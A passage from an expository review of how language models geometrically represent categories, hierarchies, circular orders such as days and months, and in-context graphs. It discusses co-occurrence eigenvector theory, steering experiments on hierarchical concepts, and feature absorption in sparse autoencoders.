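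Two dimensions are enough to make every token a corner, since we can place all the tokens on a circle, but the margin is again very small. With 256,128 tokens on a circle of radius 1 and a hidden state of length 1, a token's score exceeds its neighbours' by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. To make a token e times as likely as its neighbours, the hidden state would need a length of more than three billion.

A similar arrangement in 2k dimensions can single out every set of k tokens. Give each token its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, t²ᵏ). For a set of tokens numbered s₁ to sₖ, consider the polynomial

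−(t − s₁)² · (t − s₂)² · … · (t − sₖ)².

The polynomial is zero for the k tokens in the set and negative for all others. If the hidden state consists of the polynomial's coefficients without the constant term, those k tokens share the highest score. Leaving out the constant changes no prediction because it would add the same amount to every score. The polytope spanned by the token vectors is a cyclic polytope. In exact arithmetic, a model with 2,048 dimensions could single out any set of up to 1,024 tokens, whatever the vocabulary size.

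Trained models could still have tokens they can never predict. David Demeter, Gregory Kimmel and Doug Downey (2020) showed that the probability of a word inside the polytope can't exceed that of the most probable corner, and found such words in small language models. Andreas Grivas, Nikolay Bogoychev and Adam Lopez (2022) developed algorithms to search for unpredictable tokens in 150 public language and translation models. Only 13 models had any, and these tokens were too rare to affect quality much.

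High dimension explains why these tokens are rare. A hidden state in the direction of a token's own vector gives that token a score proportional to the vector's length. Another token can score higher only if its vector is much longer or points in a similar direction. If every pair of token vectors were within ten degrees of perpendicular, the other token's vector would have to be more than five times as long.

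The condition is harder to meet when a classifier has to choose a combination of labels. Grivas, Antonio Vergari and Lopez later showed that a narrow output layer makes exponentially many combinations impossible to predict. They proposed an output layer built from sines and cosines, similar to a cyclic polytope, that can predict every combination of up to k labels.

### Days and months on a circle

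A simplex treats all pairs of categories alike, but some sets have an order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around circles. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to write each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list. They grouped vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the part of the hidden states that each group reconstructed. The circles appeared in planes within these parts. The order probably comes from word statistics, since neighbouring months occur in similar contexts.

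Seven days of the week spaced equally around a circle are far from equidistant. The most distant days are 2.25 times as far apart as neighbouring ones, and for twelve months the ratio is 3.86.

A regular simplex with seven corners can project onto a plane as a regular heptagon, so a circle in a plane doesn't rule out a simplex in the full space. But a regular simplex varies equally in all six of its dimensions. For days and months, Engels and colleagues found the circle in the two directions of greatest variation at many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This unequal variation is evidence of a real circular order.

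Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models compute with the circles. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting day with every number of days up to a week, and similar prompts for months.

| Model | Days, correct answers | Months, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

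In Llama and Mistral, researchers moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of its hidden state to the average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the scores towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did. In another experiment on Mistral, they tried points throughout the plane containing the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't do the task, so finding circles in a model doesn't by itself show that the model uses them.

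The circle is convenient for this task because adding a number of days is a rotation. It also satisfies the output layer's condition, because every point on a circle is a corner. But it can't represent every probability distribution. No hidden state in the plane can make Monday and Thursday the two most likely days, because any state that favours both gives a higher score to Tuesday or Wednesday. The premise of Park and colleagues' simplex theorem therefore fails in this plane, and a model would need more dimensions to make that pair the most likely.

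Circles may be exceptional, since Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of vectors in GPT-2 and found few other interpretable shapes with more than one dimension. Their definition of such shapes excludes a simplex with one category active at a time, because it splits into separate one-dimensional features.

### Language families and geometry shared between models

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied Park and colleagues' method to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, the four languages of a family formed what the researchers call a simplex-like structure, roughly perpendicular to the vector for the family.

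Four points almost always form a tetrahedron, and Marinov and colleagues report no comparison with random sets of words. If the words for a family are the words for its languages combined, averaging over nested sets can also produce the right angle. Marinov and colleagues found that directions such as English–French and German–Spanish, which have no language in common, are nearly perpendicular. This follows whenever the languages are about equally far apart, since edges of a regular simplex that share no corner are perpendicular.

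Deviations from this pattern are more informative. Marinov and colleagues report that more closely related languages lie nearer to each other and that the overlaps between directions follow linguistic similarity. Shared spelling may explain some of this, and they note that directions involving German overlap with one for capital letters.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how 23 models from six families arrange concepts. They put about 300 words into otherwise identical prompts and computed the similarities between the words' hidden states in each model. They measured how well these similarities agreed between models and compared the result with 200 random reassignments of the words.

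If all concepts were equally similar, like the vertices of a regular simplex, reassigning the words would change nothing, and the agreement between models couldn't exceed the random baseline. Hu and colleagues found agreement above the baseline and could not explain it by how often words occur together alone. The distances between concepts are therefore unequal in ways that different models share.

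They also found that a concept's position depends on the prompt. Changing from a neutral prompt to one about, for example, a concept's sensory properties moved different words in different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Polytopes fitted to hidden states from different kinds of prompt may therefore have different shapes.

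## Hierarchies learned from word co-occurrence

Much of the geometry in Gemma's vocabulary may arise because words with related meanings tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart worked out which arrangement of vectors this produces when the words form a hierarchy. Their theory predicts that the vectors separate broad branches more strongly than fine ones. It also reproduces the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues found between parent concepts and the steps to their children. But the predicted arrangement preserves tree distances much less accurately than the best possible arrangement in flat space.

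### From word counts to vectors

The method word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, learns one vector per word from pairs of words that appear close together. Let P_ij be the probability that such a pair consists of words i and j, and P_i the overall probability of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The theory measures the deviation from chance by

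M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)),

which is 0 for unrelated words and always lies between −2 and 2.

Dhruva Karkada and three co-authors showed in 2025 that a close approximation of word2vec fits the dot products of its vectors to the table M*. The solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector v assigns each word a number so that multiplying v by the table only rescales it, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Any symmetric table is a sum over its eigenvectors:

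M*_ij = Σ λₖ · vₖ(i) · vₖ(j).

If coordinate k of word i is √λₖ · vₖ(i), the dot products between word vectors equal the entries of M*. With d dimensions, the best fit keeps the d largest eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues have no real square root, so Euclidean vectors can't reproduce their contribution to M*.

Nava and Wyart assume that M* depends only on the tree distance between two words in WordNet. To check this, they counted pairs of nouns in English Wikipedia, using a window of 16 nouns and giving closer pairs more weight. On average, M* fell with tree distance d approximately as

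f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d).

On this curve, words one edge apart occur together 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The factor is 1.18 for two edges and 1.01 for four, so most of the signal comes from close relatives. The decline also held among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so distance carries information beyond how specific the shared category is.

### Two theorems about balanced trees

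The theorems concern a complete binary tree and ignore the variation of individual word pairs around the average. Theorem 1 assumes only that each entry of the table is a function f of tree distance. It states that we can choose every eigenvector to be one of two kinds:

- a depth pattern, which has the same value for all nodes on a level
- a split pattern, which belongs to one node, has opposite values on the two branches below it, and is zero everywhere else. Within each branch, the value depends only on the level.

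The proof uses the tree's symmetry: swapping the two branches below a node changes no tree distance, so it leaves the table unchanged. When we multiply a split pattern by the table, the contributions of the two branches cancel at every node outside the branches. Inside the branches, the result again has opposite values on the two sides. Multiplication therefore never mixes a node's split patterns with those of other nodes or with the depth patterns.

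Theorem 2 orders the patterns by eigenvalue, assuming that f is positive and strictly decreasing. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern that is positive at every node. Each node's strongest split pattern has a single sign throughout each branch, and its eigenvalue is at least as large for a taller subtree as for a shorter one, so broad splits come before fine ones.

Each split pattern of a node with h levels below it consists of h numbers, one per level, so the table acts on these patterns as an h × h matrix. Each entry is the sum of f over pairs of nodes in the same branch minus the sum of f over equally many pairs in opposite branches. Pairs in the same branch are always closer, so every entry is positive. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the leading eigenvector therefore has only positive entries, which gives each branch a single sign. A taller subtree has the same matrix with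 extra rows and columns, and adding these to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue.

The seven-node tree and the fitted curve give the following four largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Nava and Wyart show the patterns in a diagram, but the numbers here are newly calculated from their curve.

| Node | Depth | Plants or animals | Flower or tree | Bird or fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
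| organism | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0 |
| tree | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.71 | 0 |
| bird | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| fish | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.71 |
| **Eigenvalue** | 3.47 | 2.71 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The split between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue than the two finer splits because six nodes contribute to it instead of two. The finer splits have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of the two patterns into each other is also a solution. In real data, we should therefore expect mixtures of splits from the same level.

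### Tests in WordNet

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart searched WordNet for complete binary trees with three levels below the root, or 15 nodes in total. They found such trees for only 21 root concepts and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. For every tree, they compared the k leading eigenvectors of the predicted and actual dot-product matrices. The score is 1 if both sets of eigenvectors span the same space, and averages k/15 for a random space.

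Both the vectors computed from Wikipedia and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B scored clearly above shuffled labels. They also scored above a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors but assigned them to its nodes at random. A different formula for the decline with distance gave similar results, as did unwhitened vectors. With two levels instead of three, 144 roots qualified, and most of them scored above the stricter control.

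The Gemma result is more informative than the Wikipedia result. Nava and Wyart computed the Wikipedia vectors directly from M* instead of training word2vec, so that test mainly shows that variation between word pairs doesn't hide the average pattern. Gemma learned its vectors by predicting tokens, without using M* or WordNet. But the score compares only the directions of the eigenvectors, so it doesn't show that Gemma's eigenvalues, and hence its distances, follow the fitted curve.

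Nava and Wyart state several limits. The theory covers word2vec-style vectors, and no one has extended it to the training of transformers, the networks behind current language models. It leaves out ambiguous words, which a language model can interpret from context. For irregular trees the splits no longer separate exactly, so Nava and Wyart treat most of WordNet as a disturbed version of the balanced case. The real M* also has negative eigenvalues, although its average still falls with distance after they are removed. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the agreement was above chance but much weaker.

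### Near right angles from co-occurrence alone

Nava and Wyart also built artificial word vectors whose dot products follow the fitted curve. They then estimated concept vectors with Park and colleagues' method, using an independently drawn 70% of each concept's words. The cosines between a parent's vector and the step from it to its child's vector clustered near zero, as in Gemma, but varied more.

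The cosines are not exactly zero even without noise. If we represent each concept in the seven-node tree by the plain average of its own vector and those of everything below it, the fitted curve gives a cosine of −0.02 between "organism" and the step to "plant", and −0.04 between "plant" and the step to "flower". The cosines are this close to zero only with averaging, since the vectors of the single words "organism" and "plant" give −0.60.

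Nested sets alone can produce such right angles, but this result is stronger because, with independent samples, the artificial vectors pass the version of the test that shuffled vectors fail. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to create the shared component that the controls on Gemma detected. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Gemma may still use the resulting geometry.

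### Tree distances under the fitted curve

A table of numbers can be a table of dot products only if it has no negative eigenvalues. The curve α·e^(−βd) meets this condition on every tree, because flat space can hold the square roots of tree distances exactly. If |xᵢ − xⱼ|² = d, then

e^(−βd) = e^(−β|xᵢ − xⱼ|²),

which is a Gaussian function of an ordinary distance, and such functions always give valid dot products. We can also construct the vectors directly. Give the root a vector of length 1, and let ρ = e^(−β). Each child's vector is ρ times its parent's vector plus √(1 − ρ²) times a new axis. Every edge on the path between two nodes then multiplies their dot product by ρ. With the fitted β = 1.235, ρ is 0.29, so a child keeps less than a third of its parent's vector.

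The distances between these vectors follow from the dot products. This calculation and the comparisons below are new and don't come from Nava and Wyart. Two nodes at tree distance d are

√(2α(1 − e^(−βd)))

apart. With α = 1.967, tree distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.67, 1.90 and 1.98. Nodes four edges apart should be four times as far from each other as neighbours, but they are only 1.18 times as far. The distortion is 4/1.18, or about 3.4.

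A three-dimensional arrangement in flat space has a much lower distortion of 1.23. In this arrangement, "organism" is at the origin, "plant" is at (1, 0, 0) and "animal" is at (−1, 0, 0). "Flower" and "tree" are at (1.5, ±0.87, 0), and "bird" and "fish" are at (−1.5, 0, ±0.87).

The gap widens for larger trees, because no two vectors are more than 1.98 apart, however distant the nodes. In a tree with 16 levels below the root, the distortion is about 27, while the embedding with one weighted axis per node stays below 2.4. The steep decline in co-occurrence increases the distortion. If co-occurrence fell off much more slowly, the distances would approach the square roots of tree distances, and the distortion of the seven-node tree would fall to 2.

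When the embedding has fewer dimensions, training on co-occurrence drops the smallest eigenvalues, which belong mostly to fine distinctions. With only the first two eigenvectors in the table above, "flower" and "tree" receive the same vector, so the distortion is infinite. This loss of detail also differs from what embedding theory would suggest, since a low-distortion embedding would use its few dimensions to keep all nodes apart.

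This kind of training therefore isn't designed to minimize distortion, and the lower bounds for trees in flat space don't affect its result. In theory it preserves the order of distances, so nodes closer together in the tree always have closer vectors. In real vectors this order is only approximate, because the curve describes averages and hardly differs from chance beyond three edges.

### Broad distinctions first in training

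An older theory predicts a similar order during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that is trained to take an item, such as a canary, and output its properties, such as being able to fly. The network only multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, so it can compute nothing that a single matrix couldn't, but it learns differently.

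The table of correlations between items and properties breaks down into patterns, each with a strength s, called a singular value. Starting from small weights, the network learns a pattern in a time proportional to

(1/s) · ln(s/ε),

where ε is the pattern's initial strength in the network. Strong patterns therefore come first. A network with a single matrix learns all patterns at nearly the same time.

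In a hierarchy, the strongest patterns are the broadest. In a simple example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The strength of the distinction between animals and plants is then proportional to √3, and that of the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose is proportional to 1. With very small initial weights, the network learns the broad distinction in about 58% of the time it needs for the fine ones.

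Before the network learns to separate birds from fish, it represents a salmon as an animal but not yet as a fish. Saxe and colleagues showed that its estimate of whether a salmon can fly rises at first and falls only when it learns this distinction. They compare this to children's temporary belief that worms have bones.

The two theories share their mathematics. In Saxe and colleagues' network, too, each coordinate of an item is its value in a pattern multiplied by the square root of the pattern's learned strength. But Saxe and colleagues supplied the items' properties as correct answers, whereas Nava and Wyart derived the hierarchy from unlabelled text. All of Saxe and colleagues' items are also leaves of the tree. Flat space can reproduce the distances between the leaves of a balanced tree exactly, but nothing in its training requires the network to do so, because it is trained to fit shared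 properties rather than the number of edges between items.

### Circles, maps and chords

The spectral approach also explains shapes other than trees. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The eigenvectors of a table of these co-occurrences are waves around the year. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue and comes as a sine and a cosine, which together place the months on a circle. This explains the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years and a rough map for US states. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses eigenvectors to explain why word pairs form parallelograms when the words differ in separate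 attributes, such as country and capital or singular and plural.

Karkada and colleagues also tested where the circle comes from. They deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words vary with the seasons. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". If hierarchies behave the same way, words such as "feather" and "nest" could bring "owl" and "bird" together even in texts that never mention both. Deleting the co-occurrences between WordNet parents and their children would test this.

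*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts in time to any group of symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, how often two chords occur close together hardly changes when both move up or down by the same interval, or when inversion swaps major and minor chords. These symmetries account for 82% of the variation in the table of chord co-occurrences. From them, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the predicted positions match the actual chord vectors with an average cosine of 0.98.

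The symmetries of a tree are the branch swaps that Nava and Wyart used. Storan and colleagues' theorems require symmetries that can move any item to the place of any other. Branch swaps can do this for the leaves of a balanced tree, but they can't exchange "bird" with "animal", so a whole hierarchy needs separate treatment.

Such geometry also appears in next-token statistics, which language models train on instead of unordered pairs of words. *Context Staircase* (2026) used a corpus of 36 billion tokens to compute which tokens tend to follow each number. In a plot of these statistics, the numbers lay along a continuous curve in roughly numerical order, before any model had learned from them.

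### Graphs in a prompt and in a model's weights

Language models can also arrange words according to a graph first introduced in the prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid, a ring or a honeycomb. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of these words in which each step followed an edge of the graph. After enough steps, the words' average hidden states formed the grid or the ring when plotted along their two directions of greatest variation.

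Park, Lee and colleagues measured the change by adding up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words. This sum, the Dirichlet energy, fell as the prompt grew longer. Soon after it reached its minimum, the model began to name valid neighbours much more reliably. They also proved that arrangements that minimize the energy without collapsing show the graph's slowest-varying patterns in their two main directions. These patterns are eigenvectors of the graph, much like the eigenvectors of M*.

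Low energy does not guarantee low distortion, because the energy depends only on the distances between neighbouring nodes. The distortion is still low for a ring of ten words, at 1.55 when the words are equally spaced on a circle. For the seven-node tree, the slowest pattern separates plants from animals but gives "flower" and "tree" the same value, as the co-occurrence model does.

Meanings learned in training can persist alongside the new graph. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the ordinary weekly circle stayed in the first two directions and the new ring appeared in the next two. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found similar rearrangements with the same task, though some models formed the graph early and then partly lost it. It also found that models often have difficulty using the new arrangement for other purposes.

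In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to store a graph in their weights. Their main example is a tree in which many equally long paths start at the root. The model learned all the edges and the first step from the root towards some of the leaves. It could then predict the first step towards the remaining leaves, with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. The vectors of a path's first and last nodes pointed in similar directions, even in models trained only on single edges.

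A model could have stored the edges as a lookup table, with unrelated vectors for the nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues showed that their models had room for such a table, that it would be about as compact as the geometric arrangement, and that on small graphs training could find it in two steps, compared with about a hundred for the geometric one. They leave open why training produces the geometric arrangement instead. In a simpler network with only input and output vectors, training favoured the graph's leading eigenvectors even when the network had dimensions to spare. With 100 available, it used only two for a ring or a grid.

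These experiments don't show how well the transformers preserve distances along the paths. Giving each path its own axis embeds the tree of paths in flat space with a distortion of at most √2. All nodes on a path would then point in the same direction, but they would also do so if they shared a single point. The similar directions the researchers measured fit both arrangements.

Some of the models clearly did not preserve distances. In networks with separate input and output vectors, and in some deeper ones, neighbouring nodes often lay far apart while nodes two edges apart lay close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training task. A node's vector has a large dot product with itself, so a model that places neighbours close together also tends to predict that a node follows itself, which never happens in the data. Directions in which the vectors alternate from node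 to node along a path correct this error. When the researchers added an edge from each node to itself, the alternation usually disappeared.

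## Places, people and organisms in the middle layers

The right angles in Gemma's vocabulary concern single tokens at the output layer. Sakata and colleagues studied names that can span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", in the middle layers of four language models. They could usually read a name's category from its hidden state. Moving the hidden state towards another category often changed the model's answer, though rarely in some models.

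### A linear map from child to parent

Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, starts from a prompt that contains both a child and its parent, such as "Tokyo" and "Japan". The child's vector s is the hidden state at the last token of "Tokyo". The parent's vector o is the average hidden state over the tokens of "Japan" at a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, s comes from layer 12 and o from layer 21. The layers in between compute o from s in a complicated way, which the method approximates by a linear map:

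o ≈ W·s + b.

To find W, Sakata and colleagues calculate how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. They average the results over eight pairs of children and parents.

The researchers then invert the map to find what in a child's hidden state indicates a given parent. An exact inverse would greatly magnify the weakest patterns in W, which are mostly noise, so they keep only the strongest patterns (160 in Llama 3.1 8B) and invert those. They apply this inverse to o − b for several examples with the same parent, average the results and scale the average to length 1, which gives one direction v for each parent.

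To recover the parent of a new name, they choose the direction that has the largest dot product with the name's hidden state h. To steer the model from one parent to another, they replace h in every layer by

h + β·|h|·(v_new − v_old),

with β around 0.1. Steering succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

The data cover places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. Each domain is a tree with three or four levels below its root, and each pair of neighbouring levels has its own map. The researchers tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only names whose parent the model had chosen correctly in a multiple-choice question, so the scores don't measure how much of each hierarchy the models know.

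### Recovering and steering

The table gives the share of successes for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains.

| Method | Parent recovered | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's hidden states | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear hierarchical encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A support vector machine finds the flat boundary that separates two groups of points with the largest margin. Because it can't predict categories it has never seen, it was trained on some of the test data, which gave it an advantage. Linear hierarchical encoding still recovered more parents in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and it steered best in 18.

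The criterion for successful steering is lenient, since the new parent only has to overtake the old one. In a related test with several answer choices, the new parent came first in 31% of cases after the edit, compared with 1% before. As a side effect, applying an edit to a name from a third category made the model's answer wrong in 21% of cases, about as often as with the support vector machine (19%).

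The paper has two further controls, which are less demanding. Steering in random directions of the same length succeeded in only 0.14% of cases. This was expected, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction that the model uses. In the other control, the researchers kept the fitted maps and the parents' directions but shuffled the parents in the test data, so that every child had a wrong parent as its correct answer. Every prediction that had been right therefore counted as an error, and recovery fell to between 0.7% and 1.8% in the four models. Fitting the whole method to shuffled pairs would have been a stricter test.

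### Information that is present and information that is used

Recovery and steering don't always go together.

| Model | Recovery, all domains | Steering, all domains | Recovery, organisms | Steering, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

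In Qwen3 14B, a readout can usually recover an organism's class from the hidden state of its name, but moving the hidden state along the readout's directions rarely changes the model's answer. A readout shows only that information is present. For example, a hidden state could contain two copies of a category along different directions, with later layers using only the first. A readout fitted to the second copy would work perfectly, yet editing that copy would have no effect. Weak steering therefore shows only that these directions have little influence on the answer, and the model may still use the organism's class through other directions.

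A low steering score can also result from the form of the prompt. The scores above come from multiple-choice questions. When the prompt instead uses plain statements such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" as examples, the average steering score in Llama 3.1 8B rises from 0.56 to 0.80, while recovery rises only from 0.75 to 0.79. In Qwen3 8B, steering rises from 0.47 to 0.72 and recovery hardly changes.

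The choice of layer matters even more. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded in 40% of cases when restricted to layers 1–10 but in only 4% when restricted to layers 12–21, even though the directions come from layer 12. By then, the model may already have copied the category to later positions in the text. Being able to read a parent from the middle layers therefore does not show that the model still uses it there.

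### Dimensions and shared axes

For Llama 3.1 8B, recovery and steering worked best when the inverse kept 150 to 250 of the 4,096 possible patterns. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the useful information lies in a subspace of relatively few dimensions.

This number is not the dimension of the hierarchy itself. In ten of the twelve combinations of domain and level, the data for this model contain at most 48 parents, so the parents' directions span at most 48 dimensions, whatever the rank of the inverse. The best rank may depend more on how much of W stands out from the noise when the average includes only eight examples.

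The results are consistent with the earlier estimate that models of this width have enough dimensions for readouts of a large hierarchy. They don't test embedding theory's lower bounds, because the experiment found the dimension that worked best rather than the smallest one that can work. To test the bounds, researchers would have to compress the parents' directions until recovery failed, and compare the dimension at that point with the number of parents and the margin.

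The experiment is more informative about whether branches share axes. The right-angle theorem for Gemma allows steps on different branches to use the same axes, whereas an embedding that exactly reproduces the square roots of tree distances needs a new axis for every edge. In the test on Asia and Africa, the inverse map forced all the parents' directions into a subspace fitted on other continents, and recovery still worked. The branches of one domain therefore largely share a subspace. The result doesn't show that individual steps are parallel, such as the steps from "Europe" to "France" and from "Asia" to "Japan".

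Different domains share much less. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when several domains or levels had to use the same map.

| Separate map for | Number of maps | Parent recovered | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one map for everything) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Each level | 3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Each domain | 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Each domain and level | 12 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

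Sharing a map between levels does little harm, but sharing it between domains does much more. When the researchers fitted a map on one domain and tested it on another, it often still recovered parents but steered far less well. The subspaces also overlapped less between domains than within them. We should expect little overlap without any special arrangement, because two random 160-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space share only about 4% of their directions by the measure Sakata and colleagues used. Five such subspaces take up at most 800 dimensions, so there is enough room for each domain to have its own.

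The researchers also report that the domains have a similar internal layout. They used persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records when the balls merge into clusters or enclose loops. These records differed by 1.88 on average between two domains and by 4.87 between a domain and a comparison set, such as nouns from film reviews. However, the domains' vectors had passed through the inverse map and had length 1, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the hidden states, which could explain part of the gap. Two equally large sets of nearly perpendicular unit vectors would also give similar records, because all their points are about √2 apart. Passing unrelated nouns through the same map would give a better comparison.

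Neither experiment compares distances between concepts with distances in the tree, so neither tests the bounds on distortion or the choice between flat and hyperbolic space.

### Editing a parent and its ancestors

If Tokyo were in France, it would also be in Western Europe and in Europe. If it were in China, it would still be in Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested whether a model's answers follow this logic. They changed only the city's direct parent, its country, and then asked separately for its country, region and continent. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the expected result.

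| New country | Country changed | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 0.42 | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 0.32 | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
| On another continent | 0.30 | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

For example, after an edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia.

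The right-angle theorem would predict both kinds of result if it held exactly for these directions. Replacing Israel with Morocco would add the whole "Africa" component, and replacing Japan with China would add nothing in the direction of "Eastern Asia". But the same results would also occur without right angles if countries in the same region merely had similar directions.

A continent changes more often than the country below it, so the changes don't seem to pass from the parent up to its ancestors. The difference is larger still for people. In a test on 28 people, an edit meant to change both an occupation and its broader category changed the occupation in 4% of cases and the broader category in 71%, so for at least two thirds of the people only the broader category changed. The edit probably shifts the broader category directly, because the occupation's direction already contains a component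 for it.

Most edits fail. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 1,400 of the 4,035 answers that should have changed across all five domains did, and the model's top answer stayed the same in 86% of the failures. Because answers tend not to change, those that should stay the same are easy to preserve. In the test on places, for example, directions from simple averages preserved the most regions and continents but also produced the fewest changes. Edits worked slightly better for well-known names, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.22 across the four models.

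### How sparse autoencoders hide a parent

All these experiments start with a known hierarchy. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that revealed the circles of days and months, could in principle find a hierarchy without labels. Each vector in an autoencoder's learned list is a feature, and ideally the features for "animal" and "bird" would both be active for a robin. But training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, which discourages it from activating both.

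Suppose p is the parent's component of the hidden state and c is what the child adds, so the hidden state is p for the parent alone and p + c for the child. An autoencoder with the features p and c needs both to reconstruct the child, while one with the features p and p + c needs only the second and is just as accurate. Training therefore favours p and p + c, which leaves the parent's feature inactive whenever the child's is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In a small artificial example with four perpendicular features, their autoencoder found all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the parent into the child.

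Chanin and colleagues found the same in Gemma 2 2B, using spelling instead of categories. One feature was active for most words that start with S but not for "short", which had its own feature. The vector for the "short" feature contained a small component in the direction for "starts with S". When they removed this component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

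Absorption is a property of the features the autoencoder learns, not of the model's geometry. If p and c are perpendicular, a linear readout along p gives the same value for the parent and the child, whichever features the autoencoder learns. Absorption should be stronger in deep hierarchies. When each concept is represented as the sum of its ancestors' axes, a concept 16 levels below the root needs 17 active features if each axis is a feature, but only one if the concept has its own feature.

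The hierarchy that appears in the features can also depend on a training setting that affects how many features are active at a time. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared features for letters with features for two-letter beginnings such as "st". When about 40 features were active at a time, the letter's feature was active in 41% of the cases where the two-letter feature was, compared with 91% when 160 features were active.

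Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different effect, in which one parent feature replaces its children's features. If k children are active at once, each with its own component of length α, encoding them separately costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active feature. Using only the parent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent is therefore cheaper when

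λ > α²·k/(k − 1).

When only one child is active, using the parent feature alone never gives a lower total penalty, because the child's own feature adds the same penalty and leaves no error. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a word that names just one kind of animal, but it could apply to a hidden state that represents several kinds at once.

### Autoencoders with a hierarchy built in

Several newer designs try to prevent absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder that must reconstruct hidden states from the first part of its feature list alone, as well as from the full list. This encourages it to put general features first. In an artificial test, it kept parent features active alongside their children.

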